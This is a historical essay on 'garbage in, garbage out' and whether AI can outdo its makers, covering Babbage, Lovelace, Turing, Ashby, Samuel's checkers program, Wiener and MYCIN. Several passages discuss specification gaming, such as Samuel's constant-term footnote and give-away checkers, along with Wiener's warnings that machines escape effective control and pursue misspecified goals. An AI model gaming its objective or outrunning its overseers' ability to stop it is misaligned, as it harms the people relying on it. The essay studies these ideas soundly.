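# Garbage in, garbage out: can an AI system be more competent than the people who built it?

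## What the claim says, and its origins from 1843 to 1957

"Garbage in, garbage out", or GIGO, is a saying from the early years of electronic computing. It means that a computer given wrong or poor inputs will produce wrong or poor outputs. People also use it to make a larger argument about artificial intelligence, that a machine has only the data, rules and goals people supply and so can be no better than those people. Both ideas are older than the phrase. The first goes back to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers from the 1820s onwards, and the second usually relies on a remark Ada Lovelace made about one of his machines.

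In his 1864 memoirs, Babbage recalled that two members of Parliament, one from each House, had asked him about his Difference Engine: "if you put into the machine wrong figures, will the right answers come out?" He wrote that he could not understand what confusion of ideas would lead anyone to ask this.

The Difference Engine made mathematical tables by repeated addition, and a small example shows why he was baffled. For a table of squares, the operator sets three numbers on the wheels: the first entry (1), the gap between it and the next entry (3), and the amount by which the gap grows each time (2). Each turn of the handle adds the gap to the entry and the growth to the gap, so the machine produces 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. If the operator sets the gap to 4 by mistake, it produces 1, 5, 11, 19, 29. Every addition is correct, yet after n turns the entry is too large by n. (A mistake of one in the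 growth setting would produce a faster-growing error, n(n − 1)/2.) The same numbers are also a correct table of k² + k − 1, which another operator might have wanted, and nothing inside the machine distinguishes the two cases.

The plain version of the slogan therefore holds for a fixed calculation. If the operator meant x but entered x′, the machine returns the answer for x′, and it cannot return the answer for x unless some information about x reaches it by another route. When there is such a route, a wrong entry need not produce a wrong answer. For example, a machine that reads each figure from three separate cards and keeps the value on which at least two agree will still give the right answer after a clerk mispunches one of them. Babbage partly noticed this. He added that he could build his later, more general machine, the Analytical Engine, so that someone could stop it partway, turn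 every movable wheel to a false digit, and still see it do the next calculation correctly. He did not explain how, and he thought the feature useless because a locked glass case would protect the wheels just as well.

### Lovelace's Note G

In 1843 Lovelace published an English translation of a paper on the Analytical Engine by the Italian mathematician Luigi Menabrea. She added seven notes of her own, A to G, that were together three times as long as the paper. Note G opens with a warning against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. Lovelace wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She said it could follow a piece of mathematical analysis but had no power to anticipate new truths.

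People who quote that line rarely quote Note F, which comes just before it. There Lovelace wrote that the engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for it, but different sets of calculations disagreed on the sign of fourteen and agreed exactly on only 101. She wrote that such discrepancies could come from the observations but more usually came from errors in the working, which the engine would eliminate entirely. She expected the engine to do only what astronomers ordered and still calculate more accurately than they did.

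Lovelace's own program is an early example of the problem the slogan later described. Note G gives a table of operations for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many formulas, and the fourth operation has a division the wrong way round. An engine that followed the published table would have returned a wrong number from good data. Babbage never built the engine, so nobody ran the program in her lifetime.

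A story from Babbage's memoirs also bears on how much "only what we order" rules out. A friend came to try the Difference Engine on some tables. While it was calculating, Babbage remarked that it was evidently finding the root of a quadratic equation. He set a bell to ring whenever the values changed sign, and the machine, which did nothing but add, found two roots, 28 and 30. The table concerned the barometer, and the person who had drawn it up had never noticed a quadratic in it.

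Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer who disliked the newspapers' term "electronic brain", brought Lovelace's sentence into the modern debate about computers. In a letter to the *Times* in November 1946, he insisted that the machines did only what their operators instructed them to do. In 1949 he quoted her in support, and *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) describes him as seemingly the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace’s Objection*, Hartree used her notes to play down Alan Turing's view that computers might outperform people intellectually; Turing answered that machines could learn.

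People could take Hartree's side of the dispute and still think computers were powerful. In July 1949 a columnist in The Spectator (1949) marvelled at a new calculator that worked 15,000 times faster than the smartest brain, but repeated a warning that it was not a mechanical brain.

### The phrase in print

The earliest known printed use of the phrase is in an article about Army mathematicians published on 10 November 1957 in *The Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the article. In it, William D. Mellin, who programmed computers for the Signal Corps, explained that a sloppily programmed problem gets an incorrect answer, and that the machine cannot correct the programmer's mistakes because "It can't think for itself." Mellin was talking about faulty programs, like Lovelace's upside-down division. The phrase was later applied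 to wrong figures, as in Babbage's anecdote. In October 1961 a Virginia newspaper used it to say that a naval supply computer depended on the quality of the information that went into it.

A third meaning was already in circulation that same year. *GIGO (1961)* (Zimmer, 2005) cites a July report in the *Los Angeles Times* in which Vice-Admiral John T. Hayward, deputy chief of naval operations, used the phrase and then added, "The system is only as good as the men who operate it."

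Nobody knows who coined the phrase, and Mellin did not claim to have. Most accounts credit George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, and Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traced how he came to be credited. An anonymous editor added his name to Wikipedia in 2007, another editor asked for a citation, a book repeated the attribution three years later, and in 2011 the book became Wikipedia's citation. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel wrote that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, while teaching a course on the IBM 305 RAMAC computer, and that he had always believed he coined it, but then he asked, "Did I?" Both dates are later than the 1957 Hammond article. Researchers may still find an earlier use, as they have already pushed the date back several times. The *Oxford English Dictionary* had dated the phrase to 1964, and Shapiro (2006), in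 *Antedatings in the Yale Book of Quotations*, found a business journal quoting it from a consultant in 1959.

### Three claims in one slogan

By the early 1960s, people were using "garbage in, garbage out" to make three different claims. The *data claim* is that wrong or poor inputs give wrong or poor outputs. The *competence claim* is that a system cannot be better at a task than the people who built or taught it. The *instruction claim* is that a machine does only what people told it to do, so everything in its behaviour comes from its makers.

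None of the three claims implies another, because each can fail while the other two hold. Only the competence claim fails for an electronic multiplier, which does what its circuits make it do and gives a wrong product when given a wrong figure, but multiplies better than any of its engineers. Only the data claim fails for a program that reads three thermometers and reports the middle value. It follows its instructions and does no better than its author would by reading the same dials, but one broken thermometer cannot move the answer outside the range of the other two. Only the instruction claim fails for a mail filter that learns from a thousand messages its designer has sorted into wanted and unwanted. It makes more mistakes than the designer, and careless sorting makes it worse, but it tells the two kinds apart using a long list of numerical weights on words. The designer did not write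 that list, could not recite it, and may never have noticed some of the clues in it.

A defender of the instruction claim can reply that the filter is still only obeying, because its designer told it to learn. That is true in a sense, but it is true of every program anyone could write, so in this form the claim can't be used to predict what the program will do. Lovelace's version was informative because ordering the Analytical Engine to do something meant spelling out each step.

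In the *Fortune* magazine article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) moves from the instruction claim to a conclusion that sounds like the competence claim. He reasoned that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program, and that a researcher must painstakingly instruct it even in how to be original, so its performance depends on "the intelligence or even genius of its preceptor". However, "depends on" is much weaker than "cannot exceed". A few paragraphs later, Burck reports that a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM consistently beat Samuel. Samuel defended human primacy by arguing that instructing a machine in intelligence takes a higher order of understanding than the machine itself will have. That may be true of skill at teaching, but the competence claim was about skill at the task.

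People draw two opposite conclusions from the phrase, and both survive in arguments about today's language models. One is that nobody should trust the machine. In a 1969 congressional report displayed by the National Library of Medicine, the author wanted to rid lay readers of the notion that GIGO stands for "Garbage in, gospel out". The other is that the machine can never become superhuman or dangerous, because it only returns what its makers put in. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* suggests that the phrase spread partly because it reassured a public worried about automation and jobs that computers were dumb beasts in need of intelligent handlers. The historian Sumner (2017) says in *Garbage in, garbage out?* that this reassurance was partly deliberate, because industry sources promoted the slogan to present the computer as a neutral tool. Some people also thought the slogan was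 an excuse. In December 1961 a Mr W. E. Patton complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that data-processing staff used "Gigo" to defend themselves, when a proper system would include controls to secure the right results.

The warning depends only on the data claim, which implies nothing about how able a machine might be. Even a brilliant analyst gets things wrong when given false figures. The reassurance depends on the competence claim to rule out superhuman machines. To rule out dangerous ones, it requires a further claim that the slogan does not supply, because an incompetent machine can do plenty of harm. Atlas Obscura gives the example of Mariner 1, an $18 million spacecraft that NASA lost in 1962 after someone mistranscribed a piece of mathematics. If anything, the warning weakens the reassurance, because unreliable output is dangerous wherever people act on it.

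### Written programs and learning systems

Mellin and Hartree had in mind a written program, in which a person works out the steps and the machine follows them. A column in Communications of the ACM points out that "AI" now refers almost exclusively to neural networks that train themselves on large sets of data.

In a learning system the programmer writes a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, the *parameters*, and leaves their values open. A *neural network* is a formula of this kind. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs with different weights and passes on a result. Write f(x; θ) for its output on input x when the parameters have the values θ. For training the designer collects n examples, each an input xᵢ with the desired answer yᵢ, or *label*, and picks a measure of error ℓ. The training procedure then looks for parameters that make the average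 error small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

It does this by repeatedly adjusting every parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers L. The formula with its final parameters is the *model*. Designers then test the model on examples kept out of training, because a model that had memorised its training examples could score perfectly on them and fail on new ones.

Four kinds of input shape such a system. The first is *rules*, meaning the code, the form of the network, the training procedure and any fixed knowledge, such as the rules of chess. The second is *examples*. Training a model to reproduce examples of what people did or wrote is called *imitation*. The third is the *objective*, the score, reward or test that training pushes the system to do well on (L in the formula above). The fourth, which only some systems have, is *feedback from the world*, meaning what happens after the system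 acts, such as winning a game or, for a robot, falling over. In *reinforcement learning*, which relies on such feedback, the system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward.

Garbage can get in through any of the four, as a bug, a wrong label, a score that rewards the wrong thing, or a faulty sensor. Babbage's wrong figures fit none of the four, because they are a badly posed question to a finished machine.

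The four also differ in how much human skill they carry. Records of expert play contain the experts' skill along with their blunders. Someone with no skill can supply an objective, since anybody who knows the rules can recognise checkmate without being able to force it. The outcome of an experiment doesn't depend on the opinion of the person who set it up. The competence claim therefore looks most plausible for a system that has only human examples to learn from, and much less plausible for one that can try things and learn from the results.

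### What counts as exceeding the designers

Here "designer" means whoever writes the program, chooses the training data or sets the objective. Outdoing the designer is the lowest of three possible standards. Samuel's program met it. A weak player's chess program could also meet it by using advice copied from a master's book, though the skill would then come from the master. A language model may answer legal questions better than the engineers who trained it because lawyers wrote some of its training text.

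A stricter standard is to compare the system with the best human at the task. The calculator described in The Spectator met this standard for arithmetic in 1949, because it could multiply two ten-digit numbers in a two-hundredth of a second.

An even stricter standard compares the machine with all human knowledge combined, including what is in books and in the heads of specialists who have never met. The 1949 calculator did not exceed that, because mathematicians could have done its sums, although large teams of them would have needed years. Samuel took the same view of his checkers program. According to Burck, he attributed its wins to memory, accuracy and speed, and denied that it used any information or technique unknown to man.

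The difficulty with this last standard is how much time to give the imaginary team of humans. With unlimited time and paper, people could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can, so no computer would ever pass. A fair version has to set a deadline, and the choice of deadline is debatable.

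## Can a program outplay its programmer? Turing, Ashby, Samuel and Wiener, 1950–1967

Outdoing the designer is the lowest of these standards, and during the 1950s people became able to test whether a machine could meet it, rather than only debate the question. Alan Turing, whose hopes for computers Hartree had disputed, replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he proposed the Turing test. He agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had not ruled out machines that could think for themselves. He then considered two stronger claims that people took her to be making.

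One objection was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. The other was that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," and admitted that this was largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurry. But he thought the objection also wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

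This is a good reply to the instruction claim. Someone can write every rule of a process without knowing where it will end, just as the person who wrote the barometer table never noticed the quadratic in it. It is a much weaker reply to the competence claim, because a faulty program or a roulette wheel can surprise a programmer without being better than he is at anything.

Turing's proposal for learning machines bears more directly on the question. He suggested writing a simple program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing one that imitated an adult's. A teacher could use rewards and punishments to make the behaviour that came just before them more or less likely. Turing noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. (A teacher who can only answer yes or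 no needs about twenty answers to pick out one behaviour from a million.) He therefore wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language as well. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, whereas someone setting up the Analytical Engine would have been expected to understand its workings.

Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a success. He said little about where such a machine would get knowledge that its teacher lacked.

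### Ashby's mediocre chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up that question in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He wanted to know whether it is true in general that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it. The old argument from design for the existence of God treats this as self-evident, as the editor explains in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers.

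Ashby's argument starts with a mediocre chess player who writes his understanding of the game into a machine as rules for choosing moves. The machine then favours the moves he would choose, so in a difficult position it may reject the best move because he would have rejected it. The moves must therefore come from something other than his judgement. Ashby suggested a random source, which doesn't depend on the designer's understanding of chess and will sooner or later produce any move, including those he would never consider.

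Most random proposals are terrible, so the machine also has to select among them. The designer can't do this for it, because he cannot tell a brilliant move from a bad one. But he knows the rules, so he can build a machine that registers whether it has won or lost. The machine keeps the ways of playing that lead to wins and drops those that lead to losses. Which ones survive depends on chess itself, so the designer's opinions about chess no longer limit how well the machine can play.

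The first step is too strong. A mediocre player's rules exclude moves that look bad to him at a glance, but a machine can apply the same rules to positions several moves ahead, and may find that a sacrifice he would have rejected wins a rook. A program can therefore outplay its author by calculation alone. Ashby's argument is better read as a claim about the author's judgement, meaning whatever he uses to score a position once the calculation stops.

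Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the beginnings of cybernetics, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right that coin tosses carry no information about which chess moves are good, and a machine that took its moves from them would just play badly in unpredictable ways. But the objection fails against the whole scheme, because the results of the games do carry information about chess, and the machine receives it without the designer having to supply it. Information theory therefore does not rule out learning chess from games. The editor of the collected papers likewise concludes that the machine's true designer is the explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information.

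Bigelow's point still matters in practice because, if the random source supplies only candidates, the good ones must be found by testing, which can take impractically long. When a fraction p of the candidates is good enough, blind trial needs 1/p attempts on average. If one side makes forty moves in a game, with about thirty legal choices at each, it has roughly 10⁵⁹ possible sequences of choices, and a loss does not show which move was the mistake. Ashby had shown that outplaying the designer was possible in principle, but his method was far too slow for chess.

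### Amplifying intelligence

Four years later Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, extended the argument from chess to any problem with a recognisable answer. He first argued that chance easily produces correct answers. A child might doodle cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has thirteen symbols. With fifty possible symbols in each place, there are about 2⁷³ strings of that length, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby then read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits, and calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they produce every false equation just as readily, so nobody can learn trigonometry from them. He concluded that people admire a genius for the ability to select, which means throwing out the wrong possibilities.

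Ashby then addressed the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can." He thought this plausible enough to need a careful answer, and he found one in the history of engines. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could have argued that because no machine gives out more work than a man puts in, no machine can amplify a man's power. Yet a modern stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Energy is still conserved, but the stoker's small effort releases much more energy from the coal.

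Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener can choose a sieve that then separates out the stones, and directors can appoint a personnel manager who then selects the staff. Ashby measured the effect in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equal possibilities. Suppose he chooses between two plumbers, Brown and Green, which is a one-bit selection. He picks Green, and his secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory. Her selection is about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000), so his one-bit selection has directed a 15.6-bit one.

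The example proves a little less than Ashby wanted. The secretary knows nothing about plumbing, and she can pick out one number in 50,000 only because the telephone company has printed names beside the numbers. Just as the stoker needs coal, an intelligence-amplifier needs a source of information about the problem, which for a chess machine means a supply of finished games.

Ashby had built a small machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four linked boxes, each affecting the others, and was supposed to keep four needles steady in their central positions. A bystander could set the connections however he liked. If the needles did not settle, the machine switched from one setting to another until they did. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 settings from a table of random numbers, without working out in advance which of them would steady the needles in which circumstances.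 The homeostat therefore found solutions its designer had not foreseen, but this is weak evidence that it was more skilled than he was, since he could presumably have steadied the needles himself with some patience.

In his larger example, someone asks a machine to find a way of organising society in which fewer than 100,000 people are unemployed, there are fewer than ten crimes of violence a week, and every family has more than £500 a year. These conditions are easy to state, but finding an organisation that meets them might be beyond anyone's ability. The designer could leave that search to the machine but would still have to define success, because the machine would accept any organisation that met the conditions. Unless someone had added a condition against it, that would include one that kept crime down by forbidding people to leave their homes after dark.

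### How Samuel's program chose a move

Arthur Samuel had by then spent several years of his spare time on a program that did more than search at random. He had a checkers program running on an IBM computer in 1952, finished a version that learned in 1955, and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel wrote that he chose checkers because its rules are simple, many people know it well enough to judge a machine's play, and nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. Exploring every line of play to the end would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

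The program therefore looked a few moves ahead, normally at least three, counting each side's moves separately, and then estimated which side had the better position. It looked further when a capture was pending, because counting the pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading, but never beyond twenty moves. Samuel usually allowed it about thirty seconds a move.

For the estimate he used a sum of weighted terms, which he called the scoring polynomial:

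score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is the difference between the two sides on some feature of the board, such as mobility. Each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts and whether it counts for or against the machine. The piece advantage compares the two sides' material, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel set this term himself and did not let the program change it.

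A program choosing a move has to allow for the opponent's reply. Suppose the machine can make move A, after which the opponent can steer to a position worth +50 or one worth −20, or move B, after which the choices are +7 and +3. A sensible opponent would answer A with the −20 position, so A is worth −20 and B, worth +3, is the better move, even though A could lead to the highest score. The program worked backwards through the whole tree of possibilities in this way, taking the largest score where the machine would move and the smallest where the opponent would. This procedure is called *minimax*. The score it gives the current position is the *backed-up* score, which is usually more reliable than scoring the current board directly because it takes the coming moves into account.

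Even without any learning, Samuel thought the result a "fairly interesting game". Some of the program's strength was therefore plain calculation.

### Rote learning

The simplest learning method Samuel tried was to have the program store positions from its games, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. Suppose the program always looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position at the end of one line of play. That position's score already reflected a three-move search, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. If it stored the new result too, a later game could extend the search to nine.

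The first attempts at this failed. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so once the program had stored enough positions, it rated all its options equally and did not favor moves that finished the game over moves that wasted time. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly every time it passed back a level, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one and a slow loss scored higher than a quick one. He called this giving the program a sense of direction.

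To save space on the tape, Samuel also gave each stored position an age, which rose as play went on and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted positions that grew too old. After playing many games against itself and against people, including several masters, and working through many published games, it had about 53,000 positions. It played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game had hardly improved, because middle-game positions are so varied that it rarely met the same one twice. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly.

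### Learning the weights by self-play

The other method was to have the program learn general lessons by working out which features of a position mattered. Samuel supplied 38 possible terms besides the piece advantage, and the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve. It had to work out the terms' weights and even their signs, so it could count a feature against the side that had it even if Samuel had thought the feature was an advantage.

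For this he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta, who played each other. Alpha adjusted its polynomial during a game, while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's polynomial, so Alpha's next opponent was stronger. (In later tests Alpha needed a majority of wins, in case one of them was luck.) If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's most heavily weighted term to zero in case it was stuck. This is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.

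Samuel had Alpha learn during the game, from changes in its own scores, because waiting until the end would have been very slow, as the chess example showed. Alpha saved its score for the current position and, at its next turn, subtracted it from the new backed-up score to get a difference Samuel called delta. If Alpha had scored a position at +4 and the backed-up score one turn later was +10, delta was +6. The earlier score had probably been too low, and the terms that had been positive in it deserved more weight. A negative delta suggested that the terms that had been negative deserved more weight. If delta was very small, the program changed nothing. In Samuel's first tests, only about 20 of the 68 moves in an average game altered the polynomial.

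The program kept a running record for each term of how often its sign agreed with the sign of delta:

C_N = C_{N−1} + (s − C_{N−1})/N

Here s is +1 if the signs agreed on this move and −1 if they did not, and N sets how much a single move counts. When N is 16, a term with a record of 0.50 rises to about 0.53 after an agreement and falls to about 0.41 after a disagreement. The program gave the maximum weight to the term with the best record and smaller weights to the others, in powers of two, so a record three times as good meant a weight eight times as large. If a record turned negative, the program reversed the sign of the term. If a term came last eight times, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with another.

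Samuel's program corrected its scoring formula using scores from the same formula, which may seem circular. Samuel called this "a logical difficulty", but argued that looking ahead makes the quality of the formula less important. Several moves ahead, a piece may have been captured, and even if the formula is crude, its score will reflect that. Over many games, the estimates made early in a line of play come to resemble the better-informed ones made at the end of it.

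Even so, Samuel saw that a program trying only to make its successive scores agree could do so perfectly by relying on terms that have nothing to do with good play. His example, in a footnote, was the number of squares on the checkerboard, which never changes. He kept the piece-advantage term fixed to prevent such solutions. The footnote is an early description of a problem that much later became known as specification gaming.

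### What Samuel withheld and what he supplied

Samuel wrote that he had consistently resisted the temptation to improve the program's play by giving it standard openings or other human knowledge of technique. When the program followed published games, he gave the printed moves no extra weight, even though they were presumably the best ones. At each turn, the program chose its own move, recorded how the printed move compared, and then made the printed move to continue the game.

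Samuel had still given the program the rules, the method of looking ahead, the piece advantage and a list of features that he thought might matter. Many of these features were loosely related to what experts consider, while others had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore and he had found them more or less by accident. He left out some experts' ideas because he could not define them well enough to program. For the rote-learning version, he also chose the weights by trying several polynomials and keeping one that agreed fairly well with masters' moves. The self-play version relied less on human experts, since it had to find all the weights except the one on the piece advantage.

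Samuel reported that in the first series of 28 self-play games, the program played extremely poorly for seven games and then improved steadily. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during games 15 to 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were describing it as a better-than-average player. But the learning was erratic. At least twenty different terms ranked first at some point, and two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed.

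Part of the trouble was that when the opponent blundered, the score jumped, and Alpha credited whatever features its own position happened to have. Samuel made the program give less weight to rises in the score than to falls, and replace terms less often. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. He warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's polynomial during some of the tests.

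The two methods also produced different styles. The rote learner soon imitated the masters in the opening. The self-play version never learned to play conventionally and tended to open weakly, but it had a good middle game. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

### A better game than its programmer's

Samuel concluded that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play a better game of checkers than the person who wrote the program. For at least one task, this contradicts the claim that an AI system can't be more competent than the people who built it.

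The evidence that the program outplayed Samuel is limited. The experiments he described in detail were mostly games between two copies of the program. The evidence from games against people consists of opponents' remarks, and there was no scored match between Samuel and the program. But nobody seems to have disputed the result, and although Samuel had every reason to be proud of the program, he had none to exaggerate his own weakness at checkers. The larger uncertainty is how much of the program's advantage came from learning, because a person who calculated as it did, for thirty seconds a move and without error, would also beat Samuel. Learning added a set of weights he did not know, for features he had listed without knowing which of them mattered.

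The program could use only terms from Samuel's list, because he had found no satisfactory way to make it invent its own. If the list lacked a term for some important feature, self-play could not supply it. Samuel included many overlapping terms and hoped that they covered what mattered.

In a 1967 sequel, Samuel described a much stronger program that looked further ahead, combined its features more flexibly and made more use of recorded expert games in training. It still could not outplay the checkers masters. By then he had relaxed his rule against human help, so the later program is a less pure test of what a machine can learn from play alone.

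### Give-away checkers

Unlike the other terms, the piece advantage defined the program's goal. Samuel wrote that if he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. Learning would not correct the mistake, because the program could "only learn to play a better and better give-away game."

This is because losing a piece raises the score when the sign is reversed. Suppose Alpha moves into a capture, and the backed-up score goes from +4 to +10. Delta is positive, so the program gives more weight to the features that led to the capture, and next time it will lose the piece sooner. The lookahead, the minimax and the adjustment of weights all work as well as they did before.

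Babbage's engine had behaved the same way when the operator set the wrong gap, and produced a flawless table of something nobody had asked for. Unlike a fixed calculation, which only carries its mistake through to the result, a learning program can get better at pursuing a mistaken goal. This program would be better than its author at losing ordinary checkers, while still pursuing the wrong goal he had given it.

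The mistake would be easy to spot in checkers, since everyone knows what winning looks like and the program would lose its first proper game. Samuel also pointed out that a programmer who did not know the right sign could find it by experiment. This only works if the programmer has a separate way to tell that the results are bad. In checkers, the outcome of the game provides one, but it is much less obvious what would provide one for Ashby's machine for reorganising society.

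### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, discussed this in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which could make them dangerous as well as useful. He entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, which people took to mean that a machine must always remain under human control.

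Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers machines. After 10 to 20 hours, he reported, they were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, though still clumsy at finishing off an endgame. People who had played the machines said they showed originality in their tactics and even in the detailed weighting of their strategy. Wiener concluded that the machines had escaped the completely effective control of the man who made them.

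Samuel could not have predicted every move, but he had control in the sense that he could change any setting by hand and switch the machine off. Wiener separately argued that this might not be enough, because a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it had finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no sense of where his limbs are. In the same way, an operator may have a working off switch and learn too late that he should have used it. The machine does not have to be clever for this argument to hold, so it applies equally to a fast machine with a fixed program.

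The other half of Wiener's case was about goals. In one of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a country trains a machine to direct a nuclear war, using war games because it cannot use real wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also cited old stories about wishes granted too literally, and urged people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the purpose they really desired.

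Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, "Wiener to the contrary", puts out nothing that has not been put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces these passages, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* preserves the phrase about Wiener.

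Samuel wrote the checkers program, yet he defended the belief that Wiener had used the program to attack, that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in. The two men did not disagree about skill. Samuel had announced the year before that his program could learn to outplay its programmer, and his reply did not contradict this. They were using "put in" in different senses. Samuel did put in the final weights if the phrase covers everything that follows from the rules, but in that sense a machine could be better than everyone alive at every task and still contain nothing that was not put in. If the phrase covers only what the programmer knew, his own paper shows that something else came out. Samuel needed only the first sense to deny that machines work by magic, while the public that Wiener was worried about had drawn a conclusion from the second.

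Samuel and Wiener also disagreed less about intentions than their tone suggests. Wiener's factory example doesn't depend on the machinery having a will. The owner goes bankrupt because the machinery carries out exactly the intention he specified. Samuel's view that a machine's intentions come from its programmer fits this case well, and it fits give-away checkers even better. Samuel also conceded something when he wrote of "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer may never have thought of the intermediate aims that his rules lead to. An aim can be traced back to the programmer even if he would not approve of it or notice it in time.

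Wiener and Samuel did differ over what more capable machines would become. Wiener compared them to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. He thought that machines were coming closer to the domination that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen. This goes well beyond the bottle factory example, since a slave who manipulates his master has purposes of his own, and nothing in the checkers program corresponds to them. The program chose its weights but could not change the term that defined its task. Samuel had good reason to say that outplaying a programmer is no evidence of a will. But he too went further, concluding that there was little to fear. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

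Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He much preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had written that the danger came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will in the machine. Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid, although computers had become far more complex. But one of Wiener's fears in 1960, a war machine trained on the wrong rules for victory, is an example of that same danger. Since Samuel accepted that kind of failure, his objection there can only have been to how worried Wiener was.

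## Expert rules, noisy examples and self-taught backgammon, 1970–1997

Samuel had tried to keep expert knowledge out of his checkers program. In the 1970s many AI researchers did the opposite and built *expert systems*, programs made of rules that specialists supplied. They interviewed a doctor or an engineer, wrote down what he knew as hundreds of statements of the form "if you find this, conclude that", and had a computer apply them. The competence claim ought to be safest here, because a medical expert system plays no games and runs no experiments, so whatever it contains about medicine came from doctors.

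### MYCIN against the medical faculty

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on meningitis, which doctors often have to treat before they know which organism is causing it. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial infection.

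MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written case summaries. The people were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student, and they could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a uniform format, and nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a computer.

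| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
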